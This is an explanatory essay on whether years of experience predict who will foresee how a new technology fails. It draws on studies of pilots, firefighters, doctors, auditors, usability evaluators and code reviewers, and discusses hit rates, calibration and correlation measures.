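# Does practitioner experience predict who will foresee how a new technology fails?

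## What is being predicted, and how success is measured

When an organisation builds something new, it usually asks people with long careers how it will go wrong. Shipbuilders, hospitals and regulators do this, as do the companies and institutes that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The practice rests on the assumption that experience with older systems helps a person foresee the failures of a new one. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption for decades, but seldom the whole of it. Most studies measure how well professionals diagnose, operate or forecast things that already have a track record, so it takes judgment to say how far the results apply to new technologies.

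Some of the disagreement is about terms. *Experience* is time spent doing a kind of work, counted in years or in cases handled. *Seniority* is rank or standing in a profession, which often follows experience. *Expertise* is measurably better performance on a defined task, regardless of the person's years or rank. Larrick and Feiler (2015) define expertise similarly in *Expertise in Decision Making*, a review of research on expert judgment, requiring "superior, reproducible performance". Many studies instead choose experts by credentials or reputation. Larrick and Feiler illustrate the danger with an astrologer, who can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars without ever being right.

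### The things called experience

Experience can mean years in a trade, rank, number of cases handled, practice with the kind of system in question, or practice at finding failures, such as testers and inspectors have.

A person can have long experience overall but little in the specific job at hand, as both pilots did in the Asiana Airlines crash of 6 July 2013. Their Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slow and hit a seawall, and three passengers died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) gives the pilots' hours from the official investigation. The captain at the controls had 9,684 flight hours, but he had flown the 777 for only 33.5 hours with instructors. He believed that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, was "always working" and would hold his speed, but it did not in the mode he had triggered. The instructor beside him had 12,307 hours, 3,208 of them on the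 777, but was acting as an instructor for the first time. According to slides from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, he had supervised no trainee during his own instructor training.

The choice of yardstick can change a study's answer. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, compared 736,537 hospital admissions. After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within thirty days when their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or older. Among doctors who handled more than about 200 admissions a year, age made no detectable difference. So years alone looked harmful, and years combined with a heavy caseload looked neutral. (The outcome was deaths in ordinary hospital care, which is a long way from foreseeing how a new device will fail.)

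Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, objects to the common practice of calling anyone with ten years in a job an expert. The ten-year figure began as an average over studied careers. Some people become experts much sooner, and others never get past a competent middle level. Hours at work also rarely equal hours spent on the task. Hoffman lists five kinds of evidence of expertise: career history, professional qualifications, measured performance, whom colleagues turn to, and tests of what the person knows. He recommends using at least two kinds, ideally three.

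### Four tasks of anticipation

Foreseeing failure also takes more than one skill. Someone has to list the *failure modes*, the specific ways a system or safeguard can stop doing what it should. Engineers may draw a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into its possible causes. They may run a *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which a team lists each part's possible failures and scores their severity, likelihood and detectability. Or they may hold a *premortem*, in which the team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why.

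Judging how likely each failure is requires a different method. Organisations sometimes use *structured elicitation*, a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining expert judgments. Some use *superforecasters*, generalists chosen for their measured record of accurate forecasts.

Someone may also try to predict which *safety measure* will fail. A safety measure is anything added to prevent or limit harm, from a pressure valve to a training method for an AI model. Developers may give their answer in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Finally, someone has to get people to act on the warning.

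A person can be good at one of these and poor at another. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) note in *Domain General Models of Expertise* that a musician may sight-read well but improvise badly, and that a mechanic who knows diesel engines may not know transmissions. In the Asiana case, an instructor who had flown with the captain before the accident found him badly prepared and weak at monitoring the flight, but let the matter rest because the captain still had training flights to complete. The instructor's judgment looks good now, but two other instructors had seen nothing wrong, and a *postmortem*, the written investigation after a failure, tends to find the warnings that came true.

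### Degrees of novelty

A *novel technology* is a design, scale or use with little or no record of past failures. For example, a power grid store built from thousands of familiar lithium-ion cells is new only in scale. Putting a car's battery into an aircraft is a new use, and replacing the battery's chemistry gives it a new working principle.

Certification bodies sort technologies along similar lines. *New Technology Qualification* (2018), from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), separates existing designs pushed past their present limits, existing designs in new uses, new designs in existing uses, and new designs in new uses. DNVGL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2011) warns that proven components assembled in a novel way may amount to a new technology, and Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, also counts known products used in a new way as new technology. Practitioners'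 experience should carry over better to a bigger battery than to a new battery chemistry. This is only a presumption, because a bigger battery can also fail in ways that smaller tests don't reveal. Testing one cell, for example, can't show a fire spreading from cell to cell. A later edition of the DNVGL guidance, DNV (2019), aims for failure modes that are "relevant and complete", which is difficult to achieve for a technology nobody has yet operated.

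### Scoring two reviewers

Suppose Ruth and Owen review the plan for a hydrogen-powered ferry. Ruth lists nearly every failure she can think of, while Owen lists only a few. In its first five years, the ferry fails in ten distinct ways, including most of those Owen listed.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes listed | 60 | 5 |
| Listed and later happened | 9 | 4 |
| Hit rate (of 10 real failures) | 90% | 40% |
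| False alarms | 51 | 1 |
| Share of warnings that came true | 15% | 80% |
| Probability stated for each warning | 15% | 95% |

The *hit rate* is the share of real failures that the reviewer predicted, and *false alarms* are predicted failures that never occurred. Which reviewer did better depends on how long the warnings take to check and how serious the failures are. If an engineer needs two days to check each warning, Ruth's list takes 120 days and Owen's takes ten. In the extra 110 days, the engineer finds five more real failures. That is worth the time if one of them is a hydrogen leak, but not if all five are sticking doors.

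*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ruth gave each of her 60 items a 15% chance, which implies nine failures, and nine happened. Her calibration is perfect, but giving every item the same probability didn't help the engineers decide which to fix first. Owen said 95% on five judgments and was right on four of them (80%), but five judgments are too few to tell whether he is overconfident. If the judgments were independent, someone who is right on 95% of such judgments in the long run would still get at least one of five wrong about 23% of the time.

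Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee good calibration. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which information technology professionals estimated figures from their own field more accurately than students did. But the professionals gave narrower ranges, and in both groups, ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time did so less than half the time. By contrast, when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They get daily *feedback*, meaning information prompt and clear enough to learn from.

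Reporting only the hit rate or only the false-alarm rate can badly mislead about who is more accurate. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008), 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with confirmed cancer. Among the 21 who read mammograms routinely, those over 45 caught 81% of the cancers and flagged 32% of the healthy women, while the younger ones caught 90% and flagged 42%. Once the researchers adjusted for other factors, overall accuracy was the same in both age groups. The older radiologists seem to have needed stronger signs of cancer before flagging a mammogram.

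New technology makes this scoring harder in two ways. First, a false-alarm rate has no natural denominator. The radiologists' study had 170 healthy women to count, but nobody can count the failures that a ferry might have had and did not. Second, a warning can change the outcome, unlike a forecast of rain. If Ruth warns about a valve, the builders may replace it before it fails, and a scorer who checks only whether the valve failed would count her most useful warning as a false alarm.

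### What a correlation means in practice

Studies of experience often report a correlation, *r*, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together. A more intuitive form comes from Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Pick two practitioners at random and ask how often the more experienced one is also the more accurate. If experience and accuracy are jointly normal (roughly, each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes their relation), the probability is

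P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The proof is geometric. Let U be the gap in experience between the two people and V the gap in accuracy, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Then V = *r*U + √(1 − *r*²)W, where W is noise independent of U, and the points (U, W) scatter evenly in every direction around zero. U is positive on one half of the plane, and V is positive on another half, rotated from the first by arccos(*r*). The two halves overlap in a wedge with angle π − arccos(*r*) = π/2 + arcsin(*r*), where both gaps are positive. An equal wedge on the opposite side holds the cases where both are negative. Adding the two angles and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the probability that the gaps have the same sign, 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

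A manager who always picks the more experienced of two reviewers will pick the more accurate one about 53% of the time if experience and accuracy correlate at *r* = 0.1, about 60% if *r* is 0.3, and about 67% if *r* is 0.5. Choosing at random would give 50%. *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) repeats Dunlap's example of fathers' and sons' heights, in which the correlation is 0.40 and the taller of two men has the taller son 63% of the time. Experience is a better guide when the difference in experience is large, so someone two standard deviations above average in experience has about a 74% chance of above-average accuracy if *r* is 0.3, and about 58% if it is 0.1.

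A single *r* treats the relationship between experience and performance as a straight line, so it hides where the gain came from when performance improves with experience at first and then levels off. In the mammogram study, radiologists who seldom read such films raised more false alarms than routine readers, but there was no detectable difference between routine readers who read more than 5,000 a year and those who read fewer.

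### Why field data mislead

Even an accurately measured correlation can misstate the effect of experience on a person, partly because weak practitioners leave. Larrick and Feiler note that children with less talent for sport or music tend to give up, so the people who have put in thousands of hours were probably better to begin with. Similarly, some of the difference between engineers with twenty years' experience and engineers with two may exist because weaker engineers quit. The bias could run the other way in trades that promote their best people out of hands-on work.

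Senior people may also get harder cases, which makes them look worse than they are. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* describes research on thyroid operations in which the more experienced surgeons took the more complicated patients, so the researchers had to correct for it. In software, the pattern varies between projects. In one project examined in *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018), experienced developers made more complex changes and introduced more bugs, while in another they made simpler changes and introduced fewer. Harder work doesn't always explain why experienced people fail to do better. *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023) reports no relation between developers' experience and the time they took to resolve issues, and a check found no sign that the veterans had been given harder work. Tsugawa and colleagues dealt with the problem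 by studying hospital doctors who take whichever patients arrive during their shift.

Studies of professionals also cover a narrow range of skill, because everyone in them has already passed a filter. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) describes a classic demonstration from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on five aptitude tests. Across the whole group, a composite of the tests correlated at 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 who would have met the usual standards, the correlation was 0.18, because they varied much less in the aptitudes the tests measured.

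Carretta and Ree want researchers to correct statistically for the restricted range of people studied. They report Damos's objection that organisations never test a wholly unscreened population, so the uncorrected correlation is the realistic one. Each figure suits a different decision. The correlation among qualified people is useful for choosing between reviewers with ten and twenty years of experience, but deciding whether reviewers need any experience at all requires a correlation that also covers people without it, which a study of veterans cannot provide.

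### Three positions

Three views of the value of experience run through this research. They can all be right about different tasks and different degrees of novelty.

One view is that experience is the best guide available, because long practice teaches people to recognise situations quickly and understand what causes what, so they notice trouble that a newcomer would miss. The best-known source of this view is the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of firefighters and other practitioners.

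Another view is that people become competent in their first years, after which more experience improves their judgment slightly or not at all. People who hold this view usually cite Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson's review of expert judgment and Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts.

Experience can mislead when the technology is new. Veterans may fit an unfamiliar system into a pattern they already know, and so overlook how it differs. Erik Dane, who studies organisations, calls this entrenchment.

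## The case that experience is the best guide

Much of the trust in veterans rests on research into how they handle emergencies. In 1985, Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers for the US Army, which wanted to know how people make urgent, life-or-death decisions. The officers averaged 23 years of firefighting experience, and none had less than 12. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) analysed 32 incidents they described and identified 156 points where an officer could have acted differently. The officers rarely compared options, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices, and many did not think they had made a decision at all. In 127 of the 156 cases, they recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way.

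### From recognition to foresight

Klein's team called their explanation the *recognition-primed decision model*. An officer notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and matches them to a pattern formed over many earlier fires. He then knows the likely cause, the usual response and what should happen next. If something else happens, he looks for a pattern that fits better. If he doubts an action and has time to consider it, he imagines carrying it out, then changes or drops it if he pictures it going wrong.

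At a burning plastics factory, a fire officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. If the water was reaching the heart of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. His crew then reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, so he went up to check for himself, and then ordered everyone off.

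In another incident, a firefighter led his men into a house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect. He saved the crew by noticing that his explanation of the fire was wrong, though he had not predicted a collapse or even suspected a basement fire.

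Supporters of experience think such cases show why veterans should generally notice trouble early. Someone who knows what ought to happen can notice when it doesn't. A newcomer at the factory would have seen the same smoke without knowing that it should have changed colour by then. The same skill may explain how the nurses described by Kahneman and Klein (2009) in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* spotted dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests revealed them. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) examined 52 incidents in which people had detected a problem, and they too emphasised the role of expertise.

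These interviews are better evidence of how veterans think than of how often they are right. Klein's team did not set out to judge whether the officers' decisions were correct, and they interviewed no beginners for comparison. They also relied on the officers' memories, and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives an officer had supposedly passed over. In a 1995 talk to wildland firefighters, *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, Klein said he had found 25 poor decisions in a database and that the most common reason by far was lack of experience. Because he counted only poor decisions, this doesn't show how often inexperienced people decide well.

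The recognition-primed decision model is also mainly about choosing what to do. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that experienced people can come up with a plausible option on their first try. Foreseeing how an unbuilt machine will fail is a different task, because there are no live cues to watch, such as the smoke from a fire, and often no quick sign that a first guess was wrong.

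### Who finds more faults

Better evidence comes from studies that give the same material to people with different amounts of experience and count the problems they find. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) asked three groups to look for flaws in a telephone banking system. They read a printed exchange in which a customer keyed in a transfer of $1,000 and learned only at the end that he had no access to the function. The novices were computer science students with no training in interface design. The usability specialists had graduate degrees in the field, several years of work in it, or both. The "double specialists" also had expertise in such telephone systems.

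| | Novices | Usability specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 31 | 19 | 14 |
| Average share of the 16 problems found | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| Noticed that customers must enter the amount in cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Noticed that customers must press # even where the system doesn't need it | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| Noticed that the menu gives each number before saying what it is for | 3% | 11% | 71% |

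General usability expertise added 19 percentage points to the average share of flaws found, and expertise with telephone systems added another 19. Most people could see that entering $1,000 as 100,000 cents was a bad idea, but specialists with both kinds of expertise did much better on flaws peculiar to telephones. For example, a number before each menu item does no harm on a screen, but a caller has to remember the number before knowing whether it matters. Nielsen concluded that these double specialists did better because of their specific experience, not necessarily because they were better usability specialists in general.

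The percentages are hit rates against a list of problems that Nielsen compiled partly from the evaluators' own reports. He had missed six of the 16 problems himself until he read those reports. He did not report false alarms, and no test with customers confirmed how much each problem mattered. So the double specialists noticed more of what the whole group considered faulty, but they may not have predicted more of what would go wrong in use.

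Adding people can partly make up for a lack of expertise. Five novices together found about half the problems on average, and it took 14 to find more than three-quarters. Two or three double specialists found between 81% and 90%.

Auditing is closer to the search for hidden failures, because an auditor who sees an odd movement in a company's accounts has to guess what error could have caused it. Libby and Frederick (1990) studied this task in *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings*. Drawing on that study and others, Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) report that experienced auditors, unlike inexperienced ones, use categories of error to recall past cases, much as the fire officers used patterns.

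An experiment by Marchant, described in *Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990), suggests that experienced auditors have useful knowledge of auditing, and not just greater reasoning ability. They were better at using analogies to explain an unexpected change in a company's accounts, but no better on a general test of analogies. Greater reasoning ability was a possible explanation because weaker auditors may have left the profession.

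People who know which errors tend to occur together can still misjudge how likely they are. In an experiment by Frederick and Libby, also described by Bonner, experienced auditors learned of a weakness in a company's controls and judged how likely various errors were. They rated the combination of two errors as more likely than either error, which is impossible. Inexperienced auditors made this mistake with only one of the two errors. The experienced auditors' knowledge of how the weakness could produce errors seems to have made the combination feel especially likely. A reviewer with similar knowledge of a technology might list its failure modes well but misjudge which are most likely.

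Hazard tests for drivers come closer to measuring prediction. In *Hazard Prediction Discriminates Between Novice and Experienced Drivers*, Crundall (2016) showed people films of traffic that cut out just before a hazard developed, and asked them what would happen next. Experienced drivers did better than novices in three experiments, and the difference was larger when the early signs were less obvious. This is good evidence that experience helps people foresee a familiar kind of danger a few seconds ahead, but a reviewer of a new technology may have to foresee dangers that are years away and that nobody has yet encountered.

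### Years or relevant practice

Bonner's experiments separate time in the profession from knowledge of a particular task. In the first experiment, Bonner asked 38 auditors with about two years' experience and 28 with nearly seven years' experience to judge which of 16 facts were relevant to a risk assessment. Some assessed the risk that a company's own controls would miss an error, a task both groups knew. Others assessed the risk that an auditor's analytical procedures would miss one, a task auditors normally take on later in their careers. Bonner scored each auditor by subtracting the number of irrelevant facts they accepted from the number of relevant ones.

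Experience made no detectable difference on the familiar job, and on the more advanced job it helped at only one of the two firms in the study. That firm gave its auditors a form for the assessment and detailed instructions on which facts mattered. Experienced auditors at both firms recognised the relevant facts equally well, but those at the firm without the form also accepted many more irrelevant ones. With only two firms to compare, Bonner could not prove that the form and instructions were the reason, but auditors with similar years in the profession had clearly not developed the same skill.

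A second experiment, with 64 other auditors, examined how much weight they gave each fact. On the advanced job, predicted judgments correlated at 0.74 on average for pairs of experienced auditors, against 0.20 for inexperienced pairs. These correlations measure agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody had a correct set of weights to compare the auditors' weights with, and experienced auditors who learned the same rules could agree and still be wrong.

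Studies of software also find that experience with the particular thing matters most. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, traced code that needed bug fixes back to its writers and found that experience with that particular file mattered more than general experience. But they measured who introduced faults, and a person can write careful code without being good at finding other people's mistakes.

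In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) used an automatic classifier to judge the usefulness of about 1.5 million comments on proposed code changes at Microsoft. Reviewers who already knew a file made a higher proportion of useful comments on it than those seeing it for the first time. The proportion also rose sharply during a reviewer's first year at the company, then levelled off. This measure resembles the share of Ruth's and Owen's warnings that came true, and does not account for faults that every reviewer missed.

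People who favour experience can accept all this and argue that years are a rough measure of relevant practice, since nobody acquires it without spending time on the job. But an organisation that can find out what a reviewer has worked on has little reason to rely on years. In Nielsen's study, someone choosing reviewers for the banking system would have done better to ask about experience with telephone systems than about years in usability.

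### Old failures in new technology

The argument for consulting veterans about new technology is that most of a new system is usually familiar. A hydrogen ferry uses an unusual fuel, but its pumps, valves, seals, alarms and crew can fail in the same ways as those on other ships. A marine engineer who has never seen a hydrogen ferry may still know which valves corrode in salt air and which inspections a tired crew will skip.

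At a burning apartment building, one of Klein's fire officers noticed a billboard near the roof and remembered another billboard that had collapsed and endangered firefighters and onlookers. He ordered the crowd to move back. He could foresee the danger without having seen this building before because he knew how one part of it could fail. Similarly, before the Titan submersible imploded in 2023, people with long experience of submersibles warned about its design.

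Practitioners may also know how people really use equipment. The banking system's printed instructions told customers to press # after each entry, but Nielsen thought customers would very probably forget. As the table shows, 71% of the double specialists objected to the unnecessary keypresses, but only one of the 31 students did. A designer who assumes that everyone will follow the instructions could miss this kind of failure in any system, however new.

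The strength of this argument depends on what share of a new system's serious failures come from its old parts and its users rather than from what is new. None of these studies measured that share. A marine engineer is an excellent guide to a hydrogen ferry if its worst failures come from worn seals and skipped inspections, but may have little to offer beyond general caution if they come from the way hydrogen behaves in a space designed for diesel.

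### When the situation really is unfamiliar

The main objection to this case is that nearly all its evidence comes from familiar systems with known faults. The closest to an exception among the fires Klein studied was one at an oil pumping station, which took about a week to control. The local firefighters had never faced anything like it, and Klein and colleagues did not consider them experts on it. The firefighters deliberated in groups, sometimes for hours, and eventually brought in consultants. A supporter of experience could reply that they were right to find people with more relevant experience, but with a truly novel technology there may be no such people.

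Mental simulation can also fail when people put familiar equipment to a new use. In another incident, a woman was dangling from the supports of a highway sign. The officer in charge imagined using two standard rescue harnesses and rejected both, because attaching them could have injured her or endangered his crew. He then thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves to ladders, and which he had never used for such a rescue. But ladder belts are made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer's experience had helped him foresee the problems with the harnesses, but not the obvious problem with the belt.

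Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which chess masters, after a brief look, remembered positions much better than novices if the positions could have come from real games, but no better if the pieces were placed at random. New technologies are seldom as unfamiliar as a random chessboard, since they obey the same physics as old ones and often share their parts. Still, a veteran's advantage should shrink as fewer of the patterns learned from older technologies apply.

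Knowing which faults are common may also be less useful with a new technology. Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser (1995), in *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance*, note that when accounts change unexpectedly, auditors tend to suggest frequent errors first. This is sensible when records show which errors are common, but no such records exist for a new technology, and the new design may have removed the old system's most common failure.

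Nielsen's study gives some idea of how experience carries over to a neighbouring technology. His ordinary usability specialists had no special expertise in telephone systems, but they still found nearly twice as many problems as the students, so their general knowledge was useful. However, only about three of the 50 people without telephone expertise noticed the problem with the order of the menu. Double specialists could point it out in that study, but a technology that is new to everyone has none. A project manager who heard the same warning from three people out of 50 might then reasonably ignore it.

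Reviewers of new technology also often have to work from documents, which may deprive veterans of the cues they normally use. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the visible signs, or from a list followed by a photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph, but experienced doctors did worse with the list, whether or not a photograph followed. Nielsen compared 211 problems across six interfaces and found that evaluators working from paper designs had particular trouble noticing that something was missing. In running systems, missing features were slightly easier to find than other problems, perhaps because evaluators get stuck when they need one. The paper designs and running systems were different products, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that even a good reviewer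 could read a ferry's plans without noticing that a shut-off valve is missing.

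## The case that experience adds little after the first years

Sceptics accept that professionals usually beat beginners, but think that length of experience is a poor guide to accuracy after the first few years. Most of the evidence in favour of experience compares professionals with beginners, so it does little to help someone choose between a reviewer with eight years in a field and one with 25.

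### Knowing more without predicting better

Camerer and Johnson's *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (1991) is the best-known statement of this view. It begins with an imaginary fatal disease and an expensive drug that keeps patients alive. Congress decides to give the drug to those whose lives it can extend longest, which only a few specialists can predict. The specialists know a great deal about the disease, but they are busy looking for a cure and haven't practised this kind of prediction.

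Camerer and Johnson reviewed research on real-world predictions, such as which applicants will succeed as students and which prisoners will reoffend. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of the chapter, they defined an expert as someone experienced at making predictions in a field, even if that person's results were no better than other people's. These experts often predicted no better than people with modest training, and often worse than a simple formula that gave each fact a fixed weight. Yet psychologists who studied how experts think had found that experts knew more than novices and reasoned differently.

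One explanation is that experts look for rare but telling facts. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, an expert who notices that he has just broken his leg is right to override it. But such facts are rare, and an expert who thinks he sees them too often will override the formula when it was right.

A standard equation for studying judgment helps to explain the rest. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use it to break down the correlation between a person's judgments and the truth. Without a term that is usually small, it is

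accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

*G* is knowledge, or how closely the person's weighting of the facts matches the best weighting. *R*ₑ is predictability, or how well the best formula could predict the outcome from the same facts. *R*ₛ is consistency, or how reliably the person judges similar cases alike.

Suppose a veteran engineer and a student predict how long pumps will last. The engineer's knowledge is 0.95 and the student's is 0.80. Both have a consistency of 0.8, and the predictability of the task is 0.5. The engineer's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the student's is 0.32. The engineer knows considerably more but predicts only slightly better, because the available facts don't reveal much about how long a pump will last. A formula that applied the student's weights with perfect consistency would have an accuracy of 0.40, higher than either person's.

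That doesn't mean a formula could replace reviewers of a new technology, because building one requires many comparable cases, which a new technology doesn't have. Comparing more experienced people with less experienced people is more relevant.

### Professionals against students

Kaufmann and colleagues combined 31 studies, covering 49 judgment tasks and 1,055 people. In one, doctors examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how long each would live, and the researcher compared their estimates with actual survival. After correction for errors of measurement, the average correlations between judgment and truth were:

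| Field | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.40 (6 tasks) | 0.70 (3 tasks) |
| Education | 0.62 (2 tasks) | 0.55 (2 tasks) |
| Psychology | 0.11 (4 tasks) | 0.29 (10 tasks) |
| Medicine | 0.53 (10 tasks) | none tested |
| Other fields | 0.68 (5 tasks) | 0.48 (11 tasks) |
| All fields | 0.47 (27 tasks) | 0.46 (26 tasks) |

The overall tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of the 31 studies gave experts and students the same tasks, and the students' tasks were generally easier. Before correction for measurement error, average predictability was 0.77 for the students' tasks and 0.68 for the experts'. The experts were more consistent (0.83 against 0.71), but the students' weights were closer to the best ones (0.69 against 0.57). Putting these averages into the equation gives an accuracy of about 0.38 for students and 0.32 for experts. If the students' tasks had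 been as unpredictable as the experts', the students' accuracy would have been about 0.33.

The results for single fields are also fragile. When Kaufmann and colleagues adjusted for possible unpublished studies, the experts' correlation in "other fields" fell from 0.68 to 0.31. They also excluded studies in which people received feedback during the task, so the results apply to judgment with little opportunity to learn. And because the comparison is between students and professionals, it can't show whether professionals improve between their fifth and twentieth years.

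### Reputation and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether specialists can tell which of their colleagues will be accurate. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal and plant health, and ecology. The participants had between zero and 50 years of relevant experience. After brief introductions, each participant rated everyone in the group, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do in a test.

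Participants answered five to ten questions about quantities in their field. Burgman's team knew the answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. The team scored the best guesses by their distance from the true values. Participants then discussed their answers and guessed again.

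Participants agreed closely about who would do well. Across all the workshops, self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from colleagues, even though many participants had never met before. Colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Publications and qualifications influenced the ratings less consistently.

The ratings were much worse at predicting accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlation between rating and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 afterwards, with positive values meaning that highly rated people did better. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues concluded that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

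The first part of that conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Burgman's team reported how accuracy related to colleagues' ratings, but not how it related separately to years of experience or publications. The workshops were small, so a correlation had to reach about 0.40 in the largest group and 0.55 in the smallest to be statistically significant. Pooling the six first-round results, with more weight for larger groups, gives a correlation of about 0.19 between higher ratings and greater accuracy, with a 95% margin from roughly zero to 0.37. At 0.19, the more highly rated of two people would be the more accurate about 56% of the time. The data therefore fit a modest benefit at least as well as they fit no benefit.

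Experience may also have helped people use what others told them. In a workshop on frog biology, highly rated participants did slightly worse than others before the discussion and better after it, and the correlation between rating and performance rose from −0.19 to 0.47. Burgman and colleagues attribute the change to several of the most experienced people, who improved substantially after clarifying the questions and hearing other opinions. A questionnaire that people fill in alone might miss part of what experienced people can contribute.

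### Decades in medicine

Medicine has far more data on years of practice. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance changed with their age or years in practice. In 32, doctors with more years did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Another 13 showed no relationship. In only two did doctors with more years do better on some or all measures and worse on none.

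Two more evaluations found that performance rose with experience and then fell. In one, which covered 454 doctors, those who had practised for six to 15 years gave the most appropriate care. This is close to what sceptics of long experience would expect, although their case requires only that performance level off, and this study found that it declined.

But 55 of the 62 evaluations measured whether doctors knew or followed current medical standards. All 12 that tested knowledge found that it fell with experience. For example, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which treatments help people survive a heart attack, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. Older doctors may have learned those treatments when they were standard. These findings are a good reason to check whether veterans are up to date, but they have little to do with whether veterans can foresee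 a failure that isn't in any guideline.

Only seven evaluations looked at what happened to patients. The strongest, according to Choudhry and colleagues, followed 39,007 heart-attack patients and found that deaths rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor's graduation. The standard error was 0.27%, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Choudhry's team treated age and years in practice as interchangeable, and their review could not separate the effects of experience from those of age and of having trained in a different era.

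Later research is more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers work published between June 2004 and November 2020. Of its 63 evaluations, 43% showed at least a partly positive relationship between experience and quality of care, 35% showed none and 22% showed at least a partly negative one. More experienced doctors had better results on measures of safety, particularly in surgery. Reviewers of new technology are also trying to prevent harm, so this is a serious counterexample to any general claim that experience stops helping.

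However, repetition may help surgeons rather than years of experience. Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows* describes a review of 57 studies. In 44 of them, patients did better when their surgeon had performed more operations, and in 11 they did better when the surgeon had more years of experience. The improvements were specific to the procedure, and in some studies extra years eventually stopped helping.

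Repetition doesn't always help, either. In the United States, notaries check people's identity before witnessing their signatures on legal documents. In *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, Papesh (2018) showed 848 notaries, 67 bank employees and 35 students 30 pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair was on a mock driving licence, and participants had to decide whether both showed the same person. The notaries and bank employees were right 76% of the time and the students 79%, according to the Psychonomic Society's *When experience does not lead to expertise*, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neither the notaries' years in the job, which ranged from two to 48, nor the number of identities they checked each week made any difference. Accuracy fell with age, but experience still had no effect among people of similar ages. Papesh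 notes that trained forensic examiners do beat novices at matching faces, so people can learn the skill, but the notaries had learned only what they could on the job.

### Finding security flaws

Reviewing software for security flaws is closer to foreseeing failure, because the reviewer has to imagine how an attacker could misuse a program. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. Some of the flaws allowed *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. None of the developers found all seven flaws, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate or effective.

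Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. As with Ruth's long list of warnings about the ferry, some of the difference between developers may reflect how readily they reported flaws rather than how skilled they were at finding them.

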